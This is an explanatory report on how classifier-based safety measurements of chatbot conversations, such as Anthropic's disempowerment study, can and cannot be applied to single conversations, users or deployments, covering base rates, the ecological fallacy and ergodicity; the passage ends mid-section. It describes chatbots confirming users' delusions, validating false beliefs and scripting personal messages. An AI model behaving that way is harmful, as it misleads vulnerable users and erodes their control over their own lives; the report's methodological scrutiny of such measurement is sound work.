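# Applying population-validated AI safety measures to single conversations, users and deployments

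## How safety measures are validated on large sets of conversations, and what is then claimed

Companies that run AI chatbots, and researchers who study them, want to know how often the chatbots do something harmful or undesirable, such as confirming a user's delusion or encouraging someone to leave every decision to the chatbot. Users send millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read, and most users would not want strangers reading them. Research teams therefore use software for most of the labelling. A team assembles a large collection of human-AI conversations, called a conversation corpus, and runs a classifier or a judge model over it to label responses or whole conversations, for example as unsafe. A judge model is a language model prompted to assign these labels, and a positive label is called a flag. People also label a small part of the corpus by hand, and if the two sets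 of labels agree well enough, the team publishes a rate. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has done this for conversations that might undermine a user's judgement, and OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress.

A population rate (the share of all units in a population that have some property) helps a developer decide which problems to work on. People may also use the same labels to judge a single conversation, user or deployment. A moderator may want to know whether the flag on one conversation is right, a relative whether a chatbot has harmed a particular person, and a clinic how often a chatbot it is about to install will fail among its own patients. Companies already act on individuals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Evidence good enough for the population rate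 can be nearly useless for these narrower questions.

### From a definition to a rate

A team first has to define the behaviour it wants to measure. Microsoft's *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track* calls this step systematization. Microsoft staff take a contested idea, such as an AI system demeaning a group of people, and use frameworks from linguistics and the social sciences to turn it into a definition that a labeller can apply. That definition determines what the eventual rate measures. If a team defines dependence as a user saying that they cannot cope without the chatbot, the rate will leave out dependent users who never say so.

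A developer can sample conversations at random from its own traffic, while outsiders tend to use public corpora such as WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI models. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 WildChat conversations in which the first violation comes after the opening turn, since many harmful behaviours appear only after several turns. This selection is sensible for comparing models, but it cannot show how common violations are, because the researchers chose conversations that contained one.

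The judge model then labels the whole set, while people label only a sample, often a small one, because hand labelling is slow. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a study of the companion chatbot Replika, checked its classifiers against 100 hand-labelled dialogue pairs.

The last step is reporting the rate, and reporting practices are loose. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a checklist of what to report with a published rate: whether it is raw or corrected for the judge's mistakes, how many human labels the correction uses, the judge's error rates, and which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers.

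### Sensitivity, specificity, base rate and positive predictive value

Suppose a judge model has labelled every conversation in a hypothetical corpus of 1,000, and a behaviour actually occurs in 100 of them.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the judge flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the judge does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 135, or 67%.

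Sensitivity and specificity are calculated within the columns. Sensitivity is the chance that the judge flags a conversation when the behaviour is present, and specificity is the chance that it doesn't when the behaviour is absent. Positive predictive value is calculated along the top row and is the chance that the behaviour is present in a flagged conversation. Because the top row combines both columns, this value also depends on the base rate, the share of conversations that contain the behaviour. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity will have a lower positive predictive value in a corpus where the behaviour is rarer.

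The false positives in the top row can be ordinary conversations. *Clio* (2024), a post introducing Anthropic's tool for studying usage in bulk, lists some that the company's safety classifiers produced: job seekers asking for advice on their own résumés, programmers asking about web scraping, and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

The judge in the table flagged 13.5% of conversations when the true rate was 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that any imperfect judge gives a biased rate in this way, and they set out the repair, which statisticians worked out in 1978 for imperfect tests. Write θ for the true rate and *p* for the flagged share. The flagged share has two parts, the true cases caught and the non-cases wrongly flagged:

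$$p = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the numbers above, that is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%. The corrected rate is exactly right, but the correction doesn't change any labels. The 135 flags still include 45 wrong ones, and the formula doesn't help a moderator identify them. Missed cases and false alarms partly offset each other in a rate, but when a moderator judges one conversation, there is no other error to offset a wrong label.

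Much of the advice on choosing a judge model is rightly aimed at estimating rates and comparing models. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for selecting judges by balanced accuracy, which for two classes is the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it best captures how well a judge can tell two models apart by how often each misbehaves. The paper lists as an advantage that this measure does not vary with the base rate. Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, does vary with it, so selecting a judge this way does not guarantee that its individual flags are reliable. In *EUDAIMONIA*, changing the judge model barely changes the ranking of models (a rank correlation of at least 0.96), but two judges can agree that closely on a ranking while disagreeing about many single replies.

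### The disempowerment study

The fullest public example of the pipeline is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It analysed about 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, to see how often talking to Claude might leave people with less control over their own lives.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. They rated conversations for the potential for each of these. Reality distortion potential arises when the AI could lead a user into false beliefs. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user delegates moral verdicts to the AI, and action distortion potential when a user delegates decisions or actions that depend on values, such as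 what to write to an estranged partner. They rated each potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, "mild" covers letting a minor error pass, and "severe" covers confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. They also rated four "amplifying factors", which do not count as disempowerment but might make it more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's own vulnerability.

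The analysis used Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). A model extracts attributes from each conversation, an algorithm groups similar conversations, and a model summarizes each group, leaving out private details. Analysts see the groups, and the system discards any group that comes from only a few accounts. In a test on 19,476 synthetic transcripts with a known mix of topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The design is meant to protect privacy, but it also removes unusual individuals from the results, which matters later in this report.

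Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the week of 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with no bearing on the question, mostly technical work, which left 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one on the seven scales.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all sampled conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300 (about 1,140 conversations). According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe value judgement distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and severe action distortion potential in 1 in 6,000, while mild forms were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 1 conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in less than 1% of software development conversations, compared with around 8% of conversations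 about relationships and lifestyle.

### How far the human check reaches

According to the main text, over 95% of ratings were within one severity level of the human rating. The appendix reports that one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the human exactly on 260 of these (74.29%), missed by one level on 77 and missed by two or more on 13, so 96.29% were within one level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly more exact matches (75.71%) but fewer ratings within one level (90.29%), and the researchers chose Opus because it made fewer large errors.

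"Within one level" is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that answered "mild" every time would meet it on every conversation that the human did not call severe. Opus did much better than that, as the exact matches show. Still, the standard counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, and the headline rate depends on the fine distinction between them. Repeatedly and confidently supporting a user's self-diagnosis of ADHD is an example of "moderate" in the published rating instructions, while confirming a self-diagnosed rare disease without caveats is an example of "severe" in Anthropic's summary. According to the summary, moderate reality distortion potential occurs in about 1 in 245 conversations, five times as often as severe. If the classifier rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as "severe", those cases alone would make up more than half of the severe flags.

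Sharma and colleagues do not report how often the human agreed when the classifier rated a conversation severe. A figure from this sample would in any case overstate the classifier's accuracy. The 50 conversations were all in English and came from feedback data, exchanges on which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers also added cases that an earlier classifier had called severe. These were reasonable ways to get enough rare cases to examine, but they made the sample quite unlike ordinary traffic.

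A separate test checked the screening step on 5,000 feedback conversations. The screener, a small model, threw out 12.07%, or about one in eight, of those that the larger model's full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This comparison used no human labels and cannot detect cases that both models miss. The screener kept 21.6% of the feedback conversations, nearly three times the share it kept in the main sample, which shows how different the two datasets are.

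Sampling error barely affects the 0.076% figure. With 1.5 million conversations, the usual formula gives a range of about 0.072% to 0.080%. Classification error matters more. Lee and colleagues point out that once the corpus is very large, the remaining uncertainty in a corrected rate comes entirely from the human-labelled set. In one of their examples, with a fairly weak judge, about 200 human-labelled items are needed to bring the interval under ten percentage points. A rate below 0.1% requires far more. A specificity of 99.95% would by itself wrongly flag 0.05% of conversations, two-thirds of the published figure, and no set of 50 conversations can distinguish 99.95% from 99.99%. The study is therefore better evidence that severe cases are rare than that their rate is 0.076%.

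The paper states that its results "should not be interpreted as providing high-precision estimates", and it reports a mistake in its scale for authority projection. The scale was meant to catch users who treat the AI as their master. Among 539 conversations with moderate or severe ratings, however, the second most common pattern was users making the AI call them master. Some of the flagged conversations simply contained code comments such as "Problem solved, my master". This kind of mistake does little damage to a study of broad patterns, but it would matter to a person whose conversation was wrongly flagged.

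### Behaviour, risk factor and harm

Suppose every rating were correct. It would still be a rating of potential, and the word is there for a reason.

An observed behaviour is something that appears in the transcript, such as the chatbot writing "CONFIRMED" under a user's theory that the neighbours were spying on them. A risk factor is a behaviour or circumstance that makes harm more likely. A harm is something that has happened to a person, such as coming to hold a false belief, losing money or breaking with their family. Software can detect an observed behaviour directly. Showing that the behaviour is a risk factor takes evidence that it tends to lead to harm, and showing that harm has occurred takes evidence about the person. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) build the same division into a set of detectors at Microsoft and warn that detections "are not evidence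 of harm to any individual user".

Disempowerment potential belongs in the middle category. Sharma and colleagues stopped there because their definition of disempowerment depends on a person's authentic values, which a transcript seldom shows. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the potential for disempowerment is always present, but whether the patient is disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts as the patient would want. Likewise, two people can ask Claude to write the same break-up message when one has been trying to say exactly this for months and the other will regret it within the hour.

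Users sometimes express this regret in the conversation itself. The researchers looked for such signs of "actualized" disempowerment and found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actualized action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualized value judgement distortion. They think these figures are probably too low, since people who come to regret a message rarely go back and tell the chatbot. That seems right about missed cases, but the validation was thin. The team adjusted the prompts until the classifier agreed with them on a handful of known examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many more detections. The low number of detections does show that the classifier rarely flags harmless conversations, but not what share of its flags are correct.

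Researchers can't settle the matter by checking whether users were pleased, either. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs up than average, and so did those with signs of actualized reality distortion. People who have adopted a false belief do not usually feel misled. The same behaviour may well also affect different people in opposite ways. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps one user reflect on a worry and draws another into repeatedly asking for reassurance. The paper treats this as a hypothesis to test by measuring outcomes, which a conversation alone does not show.

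### The five units of a claim

The other gap concerns the unit of the claim, meaning what the claim is about. *Mental Health AI Safety Claims Must Preserve Temporal Evidence* (Dutta and Kandala, 2026) proposes that anyone reporting a safety evaluation should state what it judges, such as a response, a dialogue, a user or a deployment population, and list the stronger claims it does not support. Five units cover most claims that people base on chatbot data. A deployment means one product or setting in which a model runs, with its own instructions, safeguards and users.

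| Unit | Example claim | Evidence the claim would need | What the disempowerment study supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | "This reply confirmed a delusion." | The reply, read in context, and a judge checked on single replies | Nothing: the ratings cover whole conversations |
| Conversation | "This conversation has severe reality distortion potential." | The share of severe flags that people confirm, in ordinary traffic | Part: a rating and its typical distance from a human one, with no confirmed share |
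| User | "Claude has distorted this person's view of reality." | The person's conversations over time, and evidence from outside the chat | Nothing |
| Deployment | "Our clinic's chatbot does this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations." | A labelled sample from that chatbot and its patients | An estimate for Claude.ai's consumer product, and nothing for any other |
| Population | "About 0.08% of Claude.ai consumer conversations that week had severe reality distortion potential." | A random sample, and labels with known error rates | Most of it: a very large random sample, and a raw rate without correction for the judge's errors |

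The study covers the bottom row well and the conversation row in part. It also covers the deployment row for Claude.ai, because the population it studied is that product's traffic. Someone who runs a different chatbot cannot use the figure for it. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between providers, since models behave differently and attract different people. They published their prompts so that others could measure their own rates. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) would require deployers to justify why evidence from elsewhere applies to their own deployment.

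A larger sample would not fill the user row, because the researchers examined each conversation in isolation, partly to protect privacy. Suppose two weeks with equal traffic each contain 1,000 flagged conversations. In the first week, 1,000 people have one each, and in the second, 50 people have 20 each. The rate per conversation is the same, but the second week looks much more worrying for the people involved. A dataset that does not link conversations to accounts cannot distinguish between the two weeks.

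Dutta and Kandala prove a general version of this. Let τ be a trajectory, the course of one user's interaction over time. Let φ(τ) be the summary of it that an evaluation keeps, and S(τ) whether it was safe. If two trajectories have φ(τ) = φ(τ′) but S(τ) ≠ S(τ′), then no scoring rule that uses only the summary can be right about both. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better judge model will help. Dutta and Kandala are concerned with evaluations that discard the order of events, so that a referral to a crisis line looks the same whether it came at the first warning sign or after several missed ones. Discarding the link between a person's conversations has the same effect.

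Even careful writers can easily shift from claims about conversations to claims about people, or from potential harm to actual harm. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion potential. This is still a claim about conversations, though it assumes that another chatbot would have Claude's rate. Anthropic's summary goes from the rate per conversation to the remark that even a very low rate "affects a substantial number of people". That is very likely true at this scale, but the study did not count people. A BOOM news report, *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, shifts from potential to harm when it describes the study as an attempt to measure "disempowerment harms" and reports "signs of reality distortion" in 1 in 1,300 chats. Similarly,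 the paper's abstract describes Claude scripting personal messages that users "appear to implement verbatim", while the lay summary on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes messages "that users send verbatim". A transcript doesn't show whether users sent the messages unless they came back and said so.

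## Checking for the ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. "Ecological" refers to the surroundings, such as a county or a school, that the averages describe. A developer can make this mistake when it cannot link conversations to people and instead compares averages across products, countries or months. Suppose the products that people use longest each day also have the most distressed users on average. Even if every average is exact, this does not show that heavy users are the distressed ones, because the distress in those products could be concentrated among the people who use them least.

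### Robinson's census figures

Social scientists noticed the problem early. Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, in an article quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), point to a 1939 paper by E. L. Thorndike and credit Selvin with naming the fallacy in 1958. The demonstration that made it famous came in between. In 1950 W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, took the 1930 US census, which covered 97 million people aged ten or over, and calculated the same correlations twice, once for individuals and once for areas. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relation.)

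Among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. When Robinson compared the percentage of Black residents with the percentage of illiterate residents by area, the correlation was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine divisions of the country. A researcher who had only the area figures would have correctly inferred that the individual correlation was positive but greatly overestimated its strength.

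For birthplace, even the sign of the group-level correlation was wrong. In Robinson's data, 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, a correlation of +0.118. But the correlation between the foreign-born share and the illiterate share was −0.619 across the nine divisions and −0.526 across the states. (Robinson used the wrong figures for the states. A correction published in 2011 gives −0.46, which is still negative.) Immigrants were more often illiterate, but they tended to settle in states where the native-born population was relatively literate, so places with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy rates.

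Robinson traced the problem to the fact that a correlation between areas uses only each area's totals, which don't show how many people belong to both groups. In New England, the census figures included 76,000 Black people and 244,000 illiterate people. From those totals alone, the number who were both could be anywhere from zero to 76,000. The actual number was 4,000, which only a count of individuals could show.

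### Splitting a covariance into two parts

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. For any population sorted into groups *G*,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y\mid G)]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(E[X\mid G],\,E[Y\mid G])}_{\text{between groups}}$$

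The total covariance equals the average covariance within groups plus the covariance of the group means. Someone who has only group averages can calculate the second term but not the first, which can be large or small and can have the opposite sign.

Take three hypothetical chatbot products with two users each.

| Product | Mean daily use | Mean distress score | Heavier user | Lighter user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
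| A | 10 min | 2 | 15 min, score 1 | 5 min, score 3 |
| B | 20 min | 4 | 25 min, score 3 | 15 min, score 5 |
| C | 30 min | 6 | 35 min, score 5 | 25 min, score 7 |

Across the three products the correlation between mean use and mean distress is +1. Inside every product it is −1, since the heavier user is always the less distressed. Over all six users it is about +0.45. The covariances add up as the identity requires:

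- Between products: [(−10)(−2) + (0)(0) + (10)(2)] / 3 = 13.33
- Within each product: [(5)(−1) + (−5)(1)] / 2 = −5
- All six users: 13.33 − 5 = 8.33

Dividing 8.33 by the product of the standard deviations, 9.57 minutes and 1.91 points, gives the correlation of 0.45. Correlations between groups usually look stronger than correlations between people because averaging removes the scatter among individuals. Robinson's equation, a version of this identity written in correlations, implies that the correlation between areas will be larger than the overall correlation between individuals whenever the correlation within areas is no stronger than the overall one.

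Whether heavier users are more distressed depends on which people are compared. They tend to be among all six people, but not among people who use the same product. *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Tam Cho and Manski, 2008) connects the ecological problem to Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses when an analyst controls for a third variable. An analyst can see this reversal with all six records, but not with only the three averages.

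The within-group figure isn't always the true one, because it depends on how we group people. We could instead group the same six people by whether they pay for a subscription. If the heavier user of each product is the one who pays, subscribers average 25 minutes and a score of 3, and non-subscribers average 15 minutes and a score of 5. The group with more use now has less distress, while the correlation inside each group is +1. The two terms have swapped values, to −5 between groups and 13.33 within them, although nobody's use or distress has changed. Geographers call this dependence on grouping the modifiable areal unit problem. It also appears in Robinson's data, where merging states into divisions raised the correlation from 0.773 to 0.946. Choosing which grouping to hold fixed takes some knowledge of what causes distress, which we can't get from the arithmetic.

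### Which claims about chatbots commit the fallacy

A claim commits the fallacy in the strict sense when its evidence consists of group averages but its conclusion is about a relation among users or conversations. Comparisons between countries carry this risk. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology papers, cites a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across nations, although studies of individuals find a positive one. Richer nations also had somewhat higher suicide rates, even though low socioeconomic status is a risk factor for suicide among individuals. Similarly, finding more loneliness in countries with more chatbot use would not show that people who use chatbots more are lonelier.

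The same applies to comparisons over time and between models. If average session length and the share of flagged conversations both rise over a year, most of the flags may still be on short sessions, perhaps those of users who joined that year. A model that has longer conversations and more delusion-confirming replies than another does not necessarily produce those replies in its longer conversations.

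Drawing a conclusion about groups from group data does not commit the fallacy. For example, a developer can compare the flagged rates of two models and conclude that one is higher. The disempowerment study also avoided the fallacy when it found more potential for harm in relationship conversations than in software ones, because the researchers had the topic and the rating for each conversation.

People sometimes also use "ecological fallacy" for several other mistaken inferences from a population figure to an individual. MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy* (2025), a methods article for researchers who collect repeated measurements from the same people, applies the term to inferring what happens within an individual from population results. This usage is common, but it groups errors that require different evidence.

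| Inference | What has gone wrong | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Countries with more chatbot use are lonelier, so heavier users are lonelier." | Ecological fallacy in the strict sense | Use and loneliness measured in the same people |
| "Heavier users are lonelier, so this user will become lonelier by using it more." | Differences between people stand in for change in one person (the problem of ergodicity) | Repeated measurements of that person |
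| "The judge model is right 95% of the time, so this flag is 95% likely to be right." | The base rate is missing | The share of flags that people confirm in such traffic |
| "8% of relationship conversations get a moderate or severe rating, so this one has an 8% chance of it." | The choice of reference class needs defending | What else is known about the conversation |
| "Claude.ai's rate is 0.076%, so our clinic's is too." | The deployment is different | A labelled sample from the clinic |
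| "Product A's users have a higher mean distress score, so a typical user of A is worse off." | A mean need not describe a typical member | The full distribution of scores |

The last row is easy to overlook. If nine of product A's ten users score 2 for distress and the tenth scores 32, their mean is 5. If every user of product B scores 4, product A has the higher mean, but nine of its ten users are less distressed than anyone using B.

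### What averages can still establish

Robinson concluded that researchers could not validly substitute correlations between areas for correlations between individuals. Later work has shown that averages can still be useful for questions about individuals.

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out in 1953 that totals always rule some possibilities out. Let *X* be the share of the population in some group, *T* the share of the whole population with some outcome, and β the unknown share of the group with that outcome. Then

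$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{T-(1-X)}{X}\right) \le \beta \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{T}{X}\right)$$

Tam Cho and Manski reproduce the original example, which concerns 409,853 women employed in Chicago in 1940. Of these women, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. Even if every nonwhite woman worked in domestic service, 6,073 white women must have too. It follows without any assumptions that between 1.6% and 8.8% of the white women worked in domestic service. For nonwhite women, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

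The method works on published chatbot figures. In the disempowerment study, about 1 conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, and 0.076% had severe reality distortion potential. These two rates don't show how often the two coincided, but they do limit it. Dividing 0.076% by 1/300 gives about 23%, so if the ratings are correct, at most about 23% of the conversations with severely vulnerable users had severe reality distortion potential, and possibly none did. As in Chicago, the bounds are widest for small groups, which are often the ones an assessor cares about. The bounds also apply to a share of a group, so they show whether a particular member is part of that share only when it must be 0% or 100%.

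A single estimate, rather than a range, requires an assumption. The statistician Leo Goodman showed in 1953 that a regression line through the area averages gives the right answer if members of a group behave alike wherever they live. The line relates the outcome to the group's share of each area's population, and its value at a share of 100% is the estimate for the group.

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, apply this to the 1968 presidential campaign of the segregationist George Wallace. In South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes, and the line correctly suggests that Black voters did not support him. In neighbouring North Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave him more votes, so the line wrongly suggests that Black voters were among his main supporters. In a survey, 0.3% of Black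 voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. The usual explanation is that white voters turned to Wallace in reaction against civil rights, and in North Carolina they did so more often in counties with more Black residents.

Kuriwaki and McCartan state a weaker condition than Goodman's. A group's behaviour may vary from area to area, as long as the variation is unrelated to the area's size and composition once the analyst has controlled for the area's measured characteristics. In the chatbot example, heavy users would have to be about as distressed in products with many heavy users as in products with few. A companion app designed to keep people talking could easily violate that condition. Adding more areas does not remove the need for the condition because, as Tam Cho and Manski explain, with two groups each new area adds one equation and two unknowns.

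The political scientist Gary King made the best-known attempt at a general method in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997). King had watched an expert witness tell a federal court in Ohio that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had voted for the Democrat. Of the witness's 23 estimates, 13 were above 100%. King's method combines the regression with the Duncan–Davis bounds, so it cannot produce such results. King reported that it worked on real datasets where the true values were known. Critics replied that it works on some datasets and fails on others, and that its diagnostics do not reliably distinguish the two.

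The recent evidence favours the critics on the main point. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's basic model needs the same strong assumption as a regression without controls. They then tested several methods on North Carolina's voter file, which records the race and party registration of 5.1 million people, using only the averages of 2,465 precincts. The individual records show that 19.5% of white voters and 73.8% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54.3 points. King's model estimated the gap at 72 points. A newer method that controls for education, income, age and distance from a city came about 6 points closer but still overestimated it, partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts had a disproportionate influence on the estimate for Black voters everywhere. An analyst comparing a dozen chatbots has far fewer groups to work with, and probably larger differences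 between them.

*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) lets a group's behaviour change steadily with the composition of its area and reports a range instead of a single figure. On the real datasets that met the method's conditions, the range was on average about 45% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds and contained the true value more than 97% of the time. When somebody will act on a claim, a defensible range seems more useful than a precise figure based on an unchecked assumption.

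### Reading group relations off individuals

The reverse inference can also fail. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* uses the term "atomistic fallacy" for assuming that an association found among individuals also holds among groups. Others call this the individualistic fallacy.

*Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed Robinson's 1930 census data with a model that included both individuals and states. The states' racial and immigrant make-up could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between them. Jim Crow laws, which segregated schools in some states, were strongly associated with illiteracy, especially among Black residents. An analyst who looked only at individuals would have found a relation between race and illiteracy but missed the association with the laws.

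A chatbot's design, like a state law, affects everyone it covers at once. If an update makes a chatbot more willing to confirm delusions, comparing heavy and light users afterward may reveal little because both groups have the new version, but a comparison with the previous version or another product could show the change clearly. Likewise, if heavier users within each product were less distressed, that would not show that a company could reduce distress by making its product more absorbing. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticizes the belief that individual-level associations are inherently closer to the causal truth. Group comparisons may be better evidence about a product's design, though they need controls for who chooses each product.

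### Questions for an assessor

1. **Does the claim relate two things, and among whom?** "Heavy users are more distressed" relates use to distress among people. A single rate, or a comparison of two products' rates, may be wrong for other reasons but does not commit this fallacy.
2. **Did anyone measure both things in the same person or conversation?** If so, ask for the correlation among individuals, both overall and within each product. If the evidence is only averages, the claim about users is unproven, however many users went into them.
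3. **Would another grouping give the same answer?** Try country, month, subscription or age group in place of product. A change of sign means that the choice of groups is doing much of the work.
4. **What do the totals rule out?** The Duncan–Davis bounds take a minute to calculate. If they already exclude the claim, there is no need for a model.
5. **If a model produced the estimate, what does it assume about similar people in different groups?** Ask whether anyone has tested it on comparable data with known individual answers.
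6. **Can the developer simply calculate the answer?** Election analysts have to work from averages because the ballot is secret. A chatbot company often holds records of individual use, and it could publish the correlation within each product without releasing a single conversation.

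## Checking whether differences between people describe change within one person

A correlation calculated from individual records avoids the ecological fallacy in the strict sense, but it can still mislead someone who wants to know about one user. Suppose a chatbot company measures each user once and finds that heavier users are lonelier. This is a between-person difference, because it compares different people. A relative worried about a particular user wants to know whether that user becomes lonelier in weeks of heavier use, which is a within-person question. The two relationships can differ in size and even in direction. Lonely people may use the chatbot more because they have few others to talk to, and each may still feel a little better after using it.

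Writers often slip from a claim about differences between people to a claim about change within one person by changing a plural into a singular. MATILDA gives an example from the psychologist Jaan Valsiner. Researchers had found that adolescents who argued a lot with their mothers tended to spend more time with their fathers. They suggested that this was because adolescents find the relationship with their mother stressful and seek out the father as an emotional reserve. But the data compared adolescents with one another, and did not show what any one of them did after an argument. Writers can just as easily turn "heavier users are lonelier" into "the more a user chats, the lonelier that user gets."

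### Averages over time and averages over people

Ergodicity is the condition under which statistics taken across people equal those taken over time in each person. The idea comes from nineteenth-century physics, when Ludwig Boltzmann and others wanted to derive properties of gases, such as pressure, from the motion of molecules. A pressure gauge averages over time, because a vast number of molecules hit it during a single reading. Physicists could not track all those molecules, so they averaged over the states the gas could be in at one moment (now called an ensemble average) and assumed that this would equal the average over time.

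In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved a theorem about when they are. Let $x_t$ be the state of a system at time $t$, and let $f$ be anything we can measure about that state. In an ergodic system,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t) = E[f(x)]$$

The left side is the average over time along one trajectory, and the right side is the ensemble average. Birkhoff showed that if a system's statistics do not change over time, the time average settles on some value from almost every starting state. That value equals the ensemble average if the system has no separate regions that a trajectory can never leave. A box divided by a sealed, insulating wall, with hot gas on one side and cold gas on the other, does have such regions. A molecule on the hot side stays fast on average and one on the cold side stays slow, so neither one's average speed over time matches the average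 for the whole box.

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates this with a spreadsheet of 100 people as rows and 100 days as columns, where each cell holds one person's minutes of exercise on one day. The average down a column is the ensemble average for that day, and the average along a row is one person's time average. If exercise were ergodic, every row and column would have the same mean and standard deviation, apart from chance variation.

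According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, the psychologist Peter Molenaar was apparently the first to connect this physics to the study of people. Psychologists usually measure many people once or a few times, and often use the results to explain what goes on inside each person. In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), Molenaar argued that this step requires ergodicity. In a passage quoted in Lundh's *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (2023), he wrote that the conditions for ergodicity are "hardly obtained in real psychological processes". He concluded that psychology's statistical methods are incomplete because they leave out the study of single individuals over time.

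### Molenaar's two conditions

Let $X_{it}$ be the distress of user $i$ on day $t$. Molenaar's first condition is homogeneity, which means that every person follows the same process. For the average, this requires

$$E[X_{it}] = E[X_{jt}] \quad \text{for any two users } i \text{ and } j$$

His second condition is stationarity, which means that the statistics of the process do not change over time:

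$$E[X_{it}] = E[X_{i,t+k}] \quad \text{for any number of days } k$$

Both conditions also apply to variances and correlations. The correlation between a user's distress on two days may depend on how far apart the days are, but not on the date.

Homogeneity can fail even when everyone responds to a change in the same way. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, describe an imaginary diary study in which everyone's anxiety falls by the same amount after a drink. A researcher then surveys a large group on one evening and finds that people who drank more are more anxious. Both results are correct, because people who usually drink more are also usually more anxious. Homogeneity fails because people have different averages, and the survey would suggest the wrong effect for every person in it.

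Stationarity fails whenever people learn, develop or decline. A student learning calculus, another of Hamaker and Schuurman's examples, will probably be more frustrated in the first week than in the tenth. A population rate can hide such change completely. Suppose every user of a chatbot stays for 100 days and is distressed only on the first day, and ten new users join each day. The platform then always has 1,000 users, ten of whom are distressed. The rate stays at 1%, but each user's risk is 100% on the first day and zero afterwards.

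The condition can be useful even if a process isn't stationary over a whole life. Hamaker and Schuurman note that some processes are approximately stationary over a limited period. An assessor might reasonably assume this for an adult's sleep over one month, but probably not for a teenager's attachment to a companion app over the first year.

### How different users can produce the same daily rate

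Suppose that ten of a platform's 1,000 users, or 1%, are in a bad state on any given day. In a rotating pattern, users take turns in random order, so each has one bad day in every 100. In a fixed pattern, the same ten users are in the bad state every day and the other 990 never are. A company that surveyed all its users daily without linking each user's answers across days would find 1% every day in both cases.

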